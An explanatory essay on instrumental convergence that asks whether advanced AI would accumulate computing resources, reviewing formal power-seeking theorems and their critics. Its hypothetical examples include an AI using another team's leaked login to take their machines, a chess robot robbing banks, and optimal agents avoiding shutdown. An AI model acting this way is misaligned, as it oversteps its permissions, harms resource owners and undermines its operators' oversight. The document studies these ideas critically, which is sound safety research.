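# Would advanced AI accumulate computing resources to keep its options open?

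## The claim and the ideas behind it

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals would share some intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. AI safety researchers have discussed it since the late 2000s, largely because it might help predict what a powerful AI system would do when nobody is sure of the system's goal. Among these resources, computing power gets most of the attention. One worry is that an advanced AI would accumulate much more computing power than it needs at the time, to keep its options open.

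Suppose a laboratory tells an AI system to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that has been unproven since 1859, and gives it 1,000 hours of chip time. The system could ask for more. It could find another team's login details in a shared folder and run its search on that team's machines. Or it could spend 700 hours now and save 300 in case a better approach turns up next week. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) recounts a more extreme version from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who speculated that such a system might consume the Earth to build supercomputers for the search. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom) also uses the example, for a machine that would want the resources people live on. The laboratory example is more instructive because it separates asking, taking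 and saving, and a reason for one may not be a reason for the others.

### Terms

An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions over many steps towards a goal. The system running the week-long proof search is an agent. Its final goal is what it values for its own sake, in this case a proof. Its instrumental goals are things it pursues because they help with something else, such as more chips, a faster search program or a working login. A misaligned agent pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. For example, the laboratory may want a correct proof, while training has left the system with the goal of producing text that an automatic checker accepts. An agent can cause trouble over resources without being misaligned in this way. If its only final goal is a correct proof, it could still take the other team's machines, because that goal gives it no reason not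 to.

Optionality means having several courses of action still available. With 300 hours of chip time left, for example, the agent can still switch methods. Option value is the extra expected value of being able to decide later, with more information. Suppose exactly one of two proof methods works, each is equally likely to be the right one, and the agent has enough chip time to try only one. If it commits today, it succeeds with probability 0.5. If it waits for a test tomorrow that uses little chip time and picks the right method nine times in ten, it succeeds with probability 0.9. The option to wait is therefore worth an extra 0.4 proofs in expectation.

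The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gives the standard measure of the value of information, which is the expected value of the best decisions made with the information minus that of the best decisions made without it. Information that could never change a decision is worth nothing on this measure. Flexibility also has no value to an agent that will learn nothing relevant before it has to act.

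Waiting also makes a result worth less to an agent, which multiplies the result's value by a discount factor between 0 and 1 for each period it must wait. At a factor of 0.9 per day, tomorrow's 0.9 chance of a proof is worth 0.81 today, which is still more than the 0.5 from using its hours today. At a factor of 0.5, tomorrow's chance is worth 0.45, so the agent does better to use its hours immediately.

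### Where the claim comes from

The usual starting point is a paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, which appeared in a conference volume in February 2008, set out to show that AI systems with harmless goals may still do harm. He lists a number of "drives" that he expects in sufficiently advanced systems of any design, and by a drive he means a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it. (Bostrom dislikes the word. Filing a tax return serves a great many human goals, he remarks, and nobody has a drive to do it.)

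The argument about resources is that all computation and physical action use up space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work), and that "almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources." Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, a reference article on the thesis, quotes the second claim as its central example.

Most of the paper is about the kind of agent that would act on this fact. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to approach the rational agent of economics, which has a utility function (a numerical score for how desirable each outcome is) and picks the action with the highest expected score. He expects this because inconsistent preferences waste resources. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis,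 and so wastes time and energy travelling in circles. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself has reason to remove such inconsistencies before anyone exploits them.

Omohundro (2013) later restated the resource argument in more detail in *Rational agents have universal drives*, using the example of a robot whose utility function rewards only winning chess games against good players. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and money would buy it chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It also has a reason to act quickly, because it can use resources for longer if it gets them sooner, and getting them first keeps others from using them. If someone else already owns the resources, Omohundro lists trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways to get them.

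Omohundro does not compare these methods. Breaking into a computer takes effort and may fail, and the owner may notice and switch the robot off, which by his account is the outcome the robot has most reason to avoid. At the end he says society should create laws and enforce them, but he leaves them out of the robot's calculation. The robbery also depends on the robot having a narrow utility function. Omohundro acknowledges this and recommends adding prosocial terms to it.

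Omohundro doesn't discuss saving resources. The advantages of speed are a reason to acquire resources early, but they have little bearing on what to do with them afterwards. His closest idea is a "resource balance principle", under which an agent divides its resources among its parts so that a little more would add the same expected utility in each. He applies it to things such as memory, sense organs and mathematical theorems, but never to the choice between using resources now and using them later. One could extend it to that choice, so that an agent would hold back an hour of chip time whenever that hour would contribute more next week than today.

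Bostrom's paper puts the idea in the form that most later writers use. He first argues that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so that a very capable system might care only about counting grains of sand. If so, knowing that a system is intelligent reveals little about its final goals, but it may reveal a good deal about its instrumental ones. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental values because "their attainment would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many different final goals and in many different situations. The thesis relies heavily on this inference from what would be useful to an agent to what the agent is likely to pursue.

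Bostrom thinks a superintelligence (a system far beyond human ability) would keep acquiring resources even after it had enough computing power to run its own mind. People accumulate wealth largely for status, mates and influence, and a system with no society to impress might lack those motives. But with mature technology, it could use matter and energy for almost any goal. Extra computing power would let it run faster and for longer, and extra matter would supply backups and defences. Getting more would also become easier, since one self-copying space probe could in time colonise much of the reachable universe after a single launch. Even a system that cared only about its home planet could use distant resources to guard the planet and calculate how best to use it.

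Modest goals do not obviously set a limit either. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to check that it had made 32 to specification, as long as checking used up nothing it valued and no other action had a higher expected utility. Bostrom argues that discounting the future does not stop expansion. Discounting shrinks the present value of a galaxy reached in a hundred million years, but it shrinks the present value of the resources needed for the probe by the same factor, because the agent will spend those resources then too.

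Bostrom's conclusion has conditions that summaries of the paper tend to omit. He draws it for what he calls a singleton, an agent with no significant rivals or opposition. He writes that agents without an easy way to acquire resources may often find that investing in more is not worthwhile, and that the same may hold for agents competing with others of similar power. He acknowledges that strategic considerations among powerful agents complicate the reasoning in ways that are not yet understood. An AI system that runs on a company's servers, under the company's monitoring, is far from being a singleton. Bostrom also describes surplus resources as always in use, for computation, verification or defense. He argues for acquiring without limit but makes no separate argument for leaving any resources unused.

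In 2016, Benson-Tilsen and Soares described the existing case as purely philosophical and responded with a mathematical model. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has since used decision theory to examine the thesis.

### Three claims in one

"An AI would accumulate resources to keep its options open" packs together claims that need separate support:

1. *Usefulness.* More resources would help an agent achieve most goals.
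2. *Excess acquisition.* An AI would take more resources than its present task needs, or than it has permission to use.
3. *Reserve.* It would hold the surplus unspent, for uses it has not yet decided on.

Usefulness can hold without excess acquisition, and Arbital has a homely illustration of why. Paying $20,000 for a plane ticket to San Francisco would get a traveller there, which is more than doing nothing would achieve. It is still a poor plan if another seller charges $400. To call a strategy convergent, one has to show that it beats the alternatives for most goals. The article makes this precise by sorting all the policies open to an agent into those that follow some strategy *X* and those that do not. For a goal with utility function *U*, the agent's best policy is

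$$\pi^{*} = \underset{\pi}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}[\,U \mid \pi\,],$$

the policy with the highest expected utility. *X* is convergent if π\* falls among the *X*-policies for the great majority of goals; Arbital suggests 90 percent, as an admittedly arbitrary threshold.

Much then depends on how broadly one describes *X*. According to the article, "acquire resources" in general passes the test easily. A maker of paperclips or diamonds can nearly always do slightly better with one more joule of energy, and it is hard to think of a plan that makes more paperclips by forgoing matter and energy altogether. A narrower strategy, such as "run the search on another team's machines without asking", has to beat more alternatives, including asking, buying, writing a more efficient program and making do with what is available. Arbital's argument that an agent would do better to ignore property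 rights assumes a superintelligence that starts out unopposed, whereas the proof-searching system in the laboratory may do best by emailing to ask for access. The final goal matters as well, since Arbital expects agents to take only the minimum they need if their tasks are bounded and their utility function penalises large effects on the world.

Several early critics disputed this step. Benson-Tilsen and Soares report that Mark Waser saw cooperation and trade as convergent goals too, and that J. Storrs Hall thought powerful AI systems would behave ethically in order to gain from trade. Frank Tipler thought resources were so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. All of these views are compatible with the claim that more resources help with most goals.

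Excess acquisition can occur without any reserve. The system that breaks into the other team's machines may run them at full capacity from the start. The 32-paperclip agent would also hold nothing back, using every new resource for another round of checks. According to Arbital, a paperclip maker with a separate desire to own resources would probably make fewer paperclips, since it would sometimes keep material that it should be turning into paperclips. An unused resource achieves nothing, so an agent needs a reason to leave it unused, such as uncertainty about its best use or the prospect of a better use later. Even a stockpile is not always a reserve in this sense. In another Arbital example, an agent that wants to keep a button pressed for as long as possible would store energy, but it would know from the start what the energy was for.

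A system can also keep a reserve without acquiring excess resources. The system that holds back 300 of its 1,000 hours has taken only what the laboratory gave it, and a careful human researcher might well do the same.

The claims need different kinds of evidence. Mathematics can provide much of the evidence on usefulness, by establishing the share of possible goals for which extra resources raise the best achievable result. Engineers can also measure whether a system does better on unrelated tasks when they give it more computing time. Neither method shows whether an agent would break a rule to get that time. Testing for excess acquisition requires observing agents that have clear limits on what they may use and extra resources within reach. It also matters whether the agent had enough to begin with. An agent that runs short and takes extra has overstepped its permission, while one that takes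 extra when it already has enough has also taken more than it needs.

Testing the reserve claim requires a record of what an agent acquired, what it used, and when. Idle chips alone are weak evidence, because a program may have crashed or the agent may have lost track of them. Stronger evidence would be holdings that grow when the agent's future tasks are uncertain and shrink once those tasks are known. An experimenter could tell only some agents what next week's task will be and see whether they save more or less than the others.

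### Why compute

Compute means chips and the hours of work they can do. It is the resource closest to an AI system, because the system runs on it. More compute lets the same system think faster or for longer, which helps with almost any task that benefits from thought. According to Arbital, an agent can act on this only if it understands that it is a program that achieves more when it runs on more compute. Training could produce similar behaviour without this understanding if developers repeatedly gave the system more compute, the system then did better, and training reinforced whatever it had done to get the compute.

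With enough compute, an AI system can also run copies of itself. Omohundro argues that copies in different places make the loss of any one less serious, and that many copies may accomplish more than one, depending on the goal. A software agent with spare chips can start another instance that already has its skills, and perhaps its goals, whereas a person who uses money to hire help has to find people, train them and win their cooperation.

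Compute can also be turned into other things. The essay *Compute As Money* compares it to money, which people can exchange for goods and labour because others accept it. With sufficiently general AI, compute can be converted because the AI does the work itself. It can earn money, obtain physical resources with the help of robots, or gain influence by talking to people. If governments or other owners restrict access to chips, compute could even become more convertible than money, since its holder could still use it to earn money, while someone with money might be unable to buy compute.

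Computing power has obvious faults as a store of value, though. According to the essay, hardware comes in many incompatible kinds, is hard to move or divide, wears out, and loses value as better chips appear, although a shortage or more capable AI software could raise its value. Cloud computing credits are easier to divide and may be transferable, but other providers are unlikely to accept them and they may expire. Chip time cannot be stored, since any hour that goes unused is lost. An agent that wanted computing power in reserve would therefore have to hold credits, continuing access to machines, or the money it could earn by running the chips now.

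## Why most goals favour keeping options open

Omohundro and Bostrom supported instrumental convergence with examples such as the chess robot and the counter of sand grains. Examples can make the thesis plausible, but they cannot establish how many goals favour the same behaviour. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) addresses this mathematically, proving that in certain environments most goals make it optimal to keep a range of options available. The paper only conjectures that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources.

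### Power as an average over goals

The proofs use a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning (a method of training AI systems by rewarding them for good results). The model consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the agent can take, and the probability of each next state, which depends only on the present state and the agent's action. A reward function represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to each state. A policy is a rule for picking an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time, after the discount factor has shrunk later rewards.

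Suppose an agent must commit to one of two servers. Server A can run only one program, and server B can run any one of three others. Once a program starts, it runs forever, and the agent cannot change servers. This gives four end states, one for each program. If we assume for simplicity that only the end states carry reward, the agent's goal is defined by how much reward it gets in each.

Someone predicting the agent's choice without knowing its goal could treat the four rewards as independent draws from one continuous distribution, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Ties then have probability zero, and each program is equally likely to be the best. Server B has three of the programs and server A has one, so B is the right choice for three quarters of goals.

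Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

- $s$ is the state whose power we want to know.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor.
- $R$ is a reward function, and $R(s)$ is the reward it gives for being in $s$.
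- $\mathcal D$ is a probability distribution over reward functions, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that distribution.
- $V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)$ is the optimal value, which is the most discounted reward an agent with goal $R$ can expect to collect from $s$ onwards.

The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and has no control over that reward. The fraction in front turns a total into an average per step. Without it, the total would usually grow without limit as $\gamma$ approached 1.

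In the server example, an agent connected to A can only get the reward of A's one program, which averages 1/2 under the uniform distribution. An agent connected to B gets the best of three rewards, which averages 3/4. B therefore gives more power, whatever the discount factor. (This 3/4 matches the share of goals that favour B only because the distribution is uniform. Under another distribution the share would stay the same and the power would generally change.)

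Both the number of states in a branch and the agent's ability to use them matter. Turner and colleagues compare a dead end with two small rooms, each with two positions. The agent can stay in either position in one room, but in the other it can stay in only one and must leave the second after each visit. With uniform rewards, the dead end has a power of 1/2, the restricted room about 0.58 for a very patient agent, and the freer room 2/3.

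### What "most" means

Both the three-quarters figure and the power of a state depend on the distribution of goals. If the only possible goal is to be in the shutdown state, the shutdown state has the most power. Turner and colleagues avoid choosing a distribution by comparing each reward function with its own rearrangements.

Suppose a goal, or reward function, gives 10 to A's program and 6, 3 and 0 to B's. These four numbers can be assigned to the four programs in 24 ways. The 10 goes to A's program in 6 of them and to one of B's in the other 18. The set of rearrangements is called an orbit, and Turner and colleagues describe its members as voting on which action is better. An action is optimal for "most" reward functions if it never loses this vote, whichever reward function one starts from. This is weaker than the ordinary meaning of "most", since a tie is enough. They add a further condition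 that stops the rival action from also meeting the definition.

The argument requires the larger branch to contain a copy of the smaller one, meaning that swapping pairs of states can turn everything the agent could do in the smaller branch into something it could do in the larger. In the example, swapping A's program with one of B's is enough. Whenever a reward function makes A the better choice, exchanging the rewards of those two programs gives a reward function that makes B better. Different reward functions remain different after this exchange, so the rearrangements of rewards that favour A cannot outnumber those that favour B.

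Few environments have a symmetry this exact. The requirement is easier to meet for an agent that cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future, because only the places where it could end up need to be compared. The paper's best-known result applies to such an agent and concerns shutdown, which the model represents as a state with no way out. If the agent could settle in several other states instead, most reward functions give the highest average reward somewhere other than shutdown, so optimal agents tend to avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player who moves into a ghost reaches a single "game over" state, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of other endings.

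An agent's patience affects whether it favours keeping options open. An agent with a discount factor of zero considers only the reward of the next state. If being connected to A and being connected to B each had its own reward, drawn from the same distribution, this agent would be as likely to choose A as B.

### The one-way street

For most goals, an agent does best by heading for the larger set of outcomes, even if this leaves it with fewer options. Suppose an agent is at a junction where it can wait for ever or enter a one-way street that leads to three permanent parking places. With rewards drawn as before, entering the street is best for a very patient agent in three cases out of four. But entering reduces the agent's power, because it can then reach only three of the four outcomes. With uniform rewards, its power falls from 4/5 to 3/4.

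Turner and colleagues caution that their long-run result describes where an optimal agent ends up, not how it gets there. They also construct an environment, consistent with the theorems, in which seeking power is not optimal for most reward functions. This can happen because a state's power is an average across goals, so a few goals that gain a great deal from the state can raise its power even if most goals are better served elsewhere.

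The counterexample limits what the theorems imply about reserves. The agent at the junction knows its own goal and where the street leads, so it gains nothing by waiting. The observer trying to predict the agent is the one who is uncertain about which outcome it wants. The count of goals measures this uncertainty and leaves out option value, which depends on what the agent itself expects to learn.

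Power also differs little between states when the agent can move back and forth between them. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, their power differs by at most $(c-b)(1-\gamma)$, where all rewards lie between $b$ and $c$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. If a patient agent could always rent a server in one step and release it in another, holding the server today would give it almost no extra power. Holding computing capacity matters more when the agent might be unable to get it back.

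### Agents that do not choose optimally

Trained AI systems rarely find the optimal policy in complicated settings, so Turner and Tadepalli (2022) drop the assumption of optimal behaviour in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They consider any decision procedure with an adjustable parameter, which could be a utility function, a setting of the reward used in training, or a number. The procedure is retargetable if, whenever it picks from a smaller set of outcomes, some change to the parameter makes it pick from a larger set instead.

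They illustrate this with a version of Pac-Man whose three endings are death, a cherry and an apple. If death has utility 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, the player chooses death. Swapping the utilities of death and the cherry makes the player choose the cherry, and swapping those of death and the apple makes it choose the apple. So for every parameter setting that leads to death, two others lead to survival. In general, if each setting that favours the smaller set has *n* separate counterparts favouring the larger one, then at least *n* times as many settings in each orbit favour the larger set. This is stronger than the 2021 definition of "most", which a tie would satisfy. In the server example, the ratio is at least three to one.

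A procedure doesn't have to be intelligent to be retargetable. One that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only on a 1 is retargetable. A procedure that always chooses death is not, because changing its parameter never changes the choice.

Turner and Tadepalli apply the idea to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player must get past traps to collect treasure. An early learning algorithm called DQN does not explore well enough to leave the first room. Changing the rewards in the other rooms cannot make it leave, so it is not retargetable in this respect. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms might stay for a key when keys earn the higher reward, and leave to fetch a sword when swords do. From this, they speculate that training methods become more retargetable as they improve, and that sufficiently advanced ones would, for most reward settings, produce agents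 that seek power.

The tendency to keep options open also depends on a system caring about distant results. The player in *Montezuma's Revenge* has five actions. Suppose it will die unless it climbs down a ladder. An agent that values particular actions for their own sake chooses one of the four fatal actions under most settings, because there are more of them, but an agent that values outcomes tends to climb down. Turner and Tadepalli say their results are less concerning for systems that are retargetable only over actions.

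### From counting goals to predicting behaviour

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes how much such theorems can contribute to the case for catastrophic risk from AI. He starts with the inference in Bostrom's thesis from what would help an agent to what the agent is likely to do. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument for catastrophe also requires that a wide range of agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

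Thorstad calls one of his five challenges premise shifting, which means proving something other than what the argument needs. Turner and colleagues prove results about preserving options and avoiding shutdown, then conjecture that optimal agents accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad finds no detailed argument connecting the two. The claim that an agent would acquire excess resources is weaker than the claim that it would cause a catastrophe, since it could take over another team's machines without threatening humanity. But the theorems don't establish even the weaker claim, because they don't compare taking those machines with asking for them.

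Another challenge is the "wise fool" problem. The models concern agents clever enough to overpower humanity, but represent them with simple reinforcement learning in which rewards attach directly to states. Thorstad doubts that the results apply to an agent that can reflect on reasons for and against shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli's work partly addresses this doubt because it covers any procedure that decides by the expected utility of outcomes, however sophisticated its reasoning. Thorstad replies that the claim that their results extend to advanced trained agents is a conjecture that needs its own argument.

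Thorstad also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the designers, which he calls designer neutrality. An agent acts on one reward function, or one set of beliefs about its rewards, and has no reason to care what it would do under a rearrangement. Counting how many rearrangements favour keeping options open helps to predict behaviour only if designers could easily have produced one of the others. Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, noting that counting every rearrangement equally may not match how likely people are to specify each one, and that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

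A related objection, which Thorstad calls amorality, concerns agents with at least a modest moral sense. Someone who meets an old lady could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most ways of reassigning the true moral values among these options would favour something other than helping, but nobody concludes from this that a decent person will probably harm her.

Thorstad's remaining challenge, threat durability, is that some of the dangers in these models have easy fixes. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does only harmless things, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of every other branch, and the same theorem then implies that most reward functions favour going there. Thorstad presents this as a dilemma.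 If agents would go to Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that all these states are much the same and value them alike, then counting states is not a good guide to what agents do.

The second possibility seems more likely to me, and the server example shows the problem. Suppose we describe A's one program as six programs that differ only in which sheep they count. If each end state's reward is drawn independently, the best end state is now on server A six times in nine, up from one time in four, though nothing an agent is likely to care about has changed. We could fix the count by giving near-identical states near-identical rewards, but then rearrangements would no longer all count equally, and the proof needs them to.

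### Comparing options without counting states

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney accepts that the existing theorems depend on narrow assumptions about goals and environments, and looks for a more general result. Tarsney uses decision trees, which have points where the agent chooses, points where chance determines what happens next, and final outcomes at the tips. Each strategy for getting through the tree yields a lottery, which assigns a probability to every outcome. The agent's options at a given point are the set of lotteries available to it there.

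Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, and he represents ignorance about its goals with a randomly generated utility function. Three conditions define "randomly generated". Swapping the utilities of outcomes leaves the probabilities unchanged, so no outcome is favoured in advance. Every region of possible utility functions has nonzero probability. The probability that the agent is indifferent between all outcomes is zero, since it would then have no goals.

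Tarsney's simplest notion of power is inclusion. One position gives more power than another if it offers every lottery that the other offers, and at least one more. According to his Proposition 1, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the position with more power in this sense. It can never do worse there, because anything it wanted from the smaller set is still available. If its favourite lottery was already in the smaller set, the agent is indifferent between the two positions, and Tarsney assumes it chooses at random.

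Proposition 2 uses a stricter notion, on which the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction. Suppose there are three outcomes, and an agent with a little computing power can raise the probability of any one of them from 1/3 to 0.5, with the other two splitting the rest equally. With more computing power, it can reach 0.6. An agent that wants one particular outcome then improves its chances from 0.5 to 0.6, and an agent that only wants to avoid one cuts the risk from 0.25 to 0.2. Every agent with any preference among the outcomes gains something, so a random agent chooses the larger set with probability 1. Such agents will also accept some risk to get more computing power. The agent that wants one particular outcome would accept up to a one-in-six chance of ending up with nothing, since 0.6 multiplied by 5/6 is 0.5.

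The Dreamland objection does not apply to these two results. Their proofs don't compare how many outcomes lie on each side, so relabelling or splitting outcomes cannot reverse them. Gallow has complained that defining power in such terms makes its usefulness true but uninteresting. Tarsney replies that the results still cover several goals on the usual list. For example, an agent that survives can typically bring about whatever would have happened without it, as well as other outcomes. Free information also never removes a lottery from the agent's options, because the agent can ignore what it learns.

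Tarsney calls the connection more tenuous for resources. If the laboratory gives the proof-searching system another 300 hours of chip time at no cost, and the system can leave them idle, it keeps every option it had and gains new ones. If the system breaks into another team's machines, it can no longer reach any outcome in which it never broke in. Tarsney concedes that real choices almost always involve such trade-offs, so inclusion will rarely, if ever, rank an agent's actual options.

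He then tries to rank more positions by letting outcomes swap places before he compares the sets, much as Turner and colleagues do. A random agent is still at least as likely to choose the position with more power, in this looser sense, as the one with less. To show that it is strictly more likely, he again has to assume that the larger set extends beyond the rearranged smaller one in every direction.

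No definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents will choose. Tarsney proves this in Proposition 5 with a choice between two kinds of influence over four outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with all but one outcome prefers to rule that outcome out, because this raises its chance of a satisfactory result from 5/6 to 1. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second position, which gives it a chance of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Which position is more powerful therefore depends on which kind of agent is more common, and we can't tell that if we know nothing about agents' goals.

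A choice between spare chips and a good reputation with the system's operators could easily have this structure. The theorem gives no general reason to expect the agent to prefer the chips.

The prediction is much stronger for an agent that could gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever the agent's goal, no position would serve it better. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, because small changes in the available lotteries make only small changes in expected utility. Tarsney argues that most agents that could gain such power would be tempted to seek it, unless their prospects were already very good or they would lose a great deal by seeking it. He thinks convergence may be of relatively little help in predicting what agents will do in a world where many compete, even the strongest cannot hope for anything like absolute power, and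 the attempt is risky. Bostrom similarly restricts his argument to an agent without serious rivals.

### Do trained systems have random goals?

Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have randomly generated goals, or anything close to them. He allows that their values may predictably make them disinclined to seek power. He also considers agents that dislike power-seeking itself, regardless of what it brings. An observer who knows nothing about an agent's preferences has no more reason to expect this dislike than an equally strong liking, so on balance the tendency to seek power may remain. But developers know something about the systems they train, and they can try to train them to dislike seeking power.

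Developers may fail to give an AI the goal they intend, but the result is unlikely to be a random rearrangement of that goal. A laboratory that wants correct proofs is more likely to end up with a system whose goal is to pass an automatic checker than with one that ranks states of the world arbitrarily. Such a near miss could be harmless, or extra computing power could be as useful for it as for the intended goal. We need evidence about training to determine which, and counting possible goals doesn't provide it.

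Turner has questioned the link between these models and trained systems. In a 2021 interview for the AI safety podcast AXRP, he drew on the 2021 paper to explain why he thought maximising an objective was an "unnatural or improper frame" for designing a transformative AI agent with the properties people want. In a footnote to their later paper, Turner and Tadepalli add a doubt about predicting how AI systems will behave. They cite Turner's argument that capable reinforcement learning does not necessarily produce systems that are best understood as optimising their reward function. Reward changes a network during training, but this does not ensure that the network will pursue reward in new situations. If this is right, a theorem about most reward functions does not automatically apply to most trained systems. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different reward settings would instil different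 internal goals, which would restore the connection.

Tarsney replies to doubts about precise probabilities that a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. That standard is reasonable for deciding whether to take precautions against a catastrophe. It is less useful for an agent with a modest task, limited permissions and operators who can shut it down, because what such an agent does depends heavily on what it would lose by overstepping. Tarsney considers the most interesting remaining calculation to be how likely an agent is to seek power when it has a limited chance of success and would lose a lot by failing.

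## From useful options to taking resources

Turner and colleagues conjecture the step from keeping options open to accumulating resources. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that they do so "without extended argument". A fuller argument would have to include the downsides of acquiring resources, because an agent can value having something without finding it worth the trouble of getting.

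### When more options cannot hurt

One result holds whatever the agent's goal. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write it as an inequality between two sets of plans. Let $\Pi_1$ be the plans open to an agent now, and let $\Pi_2$ be a larger set that contains all of them. If $V(\pi)$ is the expected value of plan $\pi$ by the agent's own standard, then

$$\sup_{\pi \in \Pi_2} V(\pi) \;\ge\; \sup_{\pi \in \Pi_1} V(\pi),$$

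where "sup" means the highest value the agent can reach or get arbitrarily close to. The reason is simple: an agent with the larger set can always ignore the additions, as the proof-searching system could if the laboratory gave it another 300 hours of chip time.

The two sides can be equal. If the search needs only 200 of the system's original 1,000 hours, the extra 300 add nothing. The inequality also applies to the best available plan. A trained system may not find that plan, or may use its new options badly.

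The result holds only if every old plan remains available, keeps its value and requires nothing extra. The agent's goal and environment must also stay the same. The free hours nearly meet these conditions. Most ways of acquiring resources don't, because acquiring them has consequences of its own.

Acquiring resources can use up money or time that other plans need. An agent with $1,000 that spends $400 on chips can no longer carry out any plan that needs more than $600, so it loses some options even if the chips give it new ones. Time can matter as much as money. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) describes a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or developing advanced technology would only delay the delivery.

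Resources may also need upkeep. Rented servers cost money by the hour, and somebody has to maintain machines that the agent owns. A longer list of options takes more time to consider, which is why Gallow thinks it can be rational to prefer a short list that someone else has selected.

Other people's responses can remove options too. If the system logs in to another team's machines without permission, an administrator may notice and stop a search that could have continued on the system's own hours. Acquiring resources openly can also cause problems because, as Gallow points out, having more options than others may lead to resentment and competition.

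Gallow uses himself as an example of how something can be useful but not worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and might fail.

Whether the system takes computing resources also depends on its alternatives. Suppose the other team's machines would raise its chance of finding a proof from 0.6 to 0.7. Breaking in carries a 10 per cent risk that the operators will notice and end the search, so the overall chance is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, which is still better than doing nothing. But if the other team would agree to an emailed request half the time, and a refusal would leave the chance at 0.6, asking gives 0.65. The system wants more machines in both cases, but whether it would take them without permission depends on how the two options compare.

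Sienicki and Sienicki warn that a state may appear more often in successful runs without having contributed to the success. For example, a system that solves easy problems quickly might have time left to collect chips. To find out whether the chips helped, an experimenter would have to compare runs that start from the same situation and differ in whether the system collects them.

### Taking resources from a region the agent does not care about

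Benson-Tilsen and Soares study resource acquisition directly. Their model divides the world into a finite number of regions. At each step, the agent allocates resources among the regions and chooses an action in each one. The action changes the region's state and may consume resources or yield new ones. Unallocated resources carry over to the next step. When the agent halts, its utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the regions' final states.

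An agent is indifferent to a region if every state of that region has the same value for it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show when such an agent would still interfere with the region. They use what they call a "cheap lunch", a way of acting in a region that returns all the resources the agent puts in and at some point yields more. Their informal example is building solar panels, which takes energy, but the panels eventually generate more energy than that. A "free lunch" is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start.

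Let $u$ be the best total the agent can achieve elsewhere without taking anything from region $i$. Suppose a cheap lunch in region $i$ would supply the resources for a plan $b$ in time for the agent to use them, and the agent could carry out both the cheap lunch and $b$. If $b$ achieves more than $u$ and the agent is indifferent to region $i$, then every optimal strategy takes resources from region $i$.

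Caring a little about the region may not protect it. If $\Delta u_i$ is the largest difference that the state of region $i$ can make to the agent's utility, the same conclusion follows whenever

$$U(b) > u + \Delta u_i .$$

The agent then gains more elsewhere than it could possibly lose in region $i$. In the laboratory, an agent that cares slightly about the other team's work but a great deal about its own proof could meet this condition.

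The theorem does not specify how the agent gets the resources. If the other team grants a request for machine time, the agent has gained resources from that region just as it would have by breaking in. (By the authors' own account, their agent trades only while trading pays more than taking.)

### A world made of bits

A toy example called the Bit Universe shows how extensively the agent takes resources. Each region is a row of cells, each containing a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain a unit of energy, which permanently turns the cell into an X. It can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, and it may give some regions more weight than others.

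Suppose there are two regions of four cells each. The agent cares only about its home region, where all four cells are 0. Using only these cells, it can get at most two 1s, by burning two cells and using the energy to change the other two. If it instead burns all four cells in the neighbouring region, it can change all four home cells to 1s. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove more generally that, as long as the other regions together contain at least as many 0s as one region has cells, every optimal strategy burns all the cells in the region the agent doesn't care about, or all but one.

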